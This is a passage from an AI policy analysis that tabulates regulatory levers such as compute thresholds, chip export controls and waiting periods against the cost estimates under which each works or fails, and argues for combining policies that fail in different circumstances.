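The table gives each lever the cost estimate under which it works and the one under which it fails.

| Lever | Works if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | A dangerous model takes a run costing billions, as with Cotra's short horizon or above | Better algorithms bring the run below $185 million |
| Revenue test | Development costs billions a year, and developers need sales to pay for it | A run is cheap enough for investors or a state to fund without sales |
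| Perplexity limit | Most of the cost of new ability is in pretraining | Reinforcement learning adds the ability more cheaply |
| Cap on research computing | Experiments are the main cost of better models | AI finds better algorithms with few experiments |
| Waiting period | Development costs keep the frontier to a few companies that evaluators can watch | Imitators can train an equally useful research model for a few million dollars |
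| Export controls on chips | Power comes from a fleet costing trillions | One cluster renting for $175 million a year is enough |
| Permits, power and finance for data centers | Replacing workers takes hundreds of new gigawatt sites | Agents need only a thirtieth of a chip each, so existing sites are enough |
| Rules for firms that use AI | Harm comes from replacing workers, which requires a fleet and many customers | Harm comes from a few thousand agents inside the developer's own data center |

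A government that doesn't know which estimate is right can combine policies that fail in different circumstances. For example, export controls do little against a small cluster, but safety tests triggered by a model's abilities would still apply to a model trained on one if its developer were under the government's jurisdiction. If the developer were abroad, the government would need an agreement with the country where the chips are.
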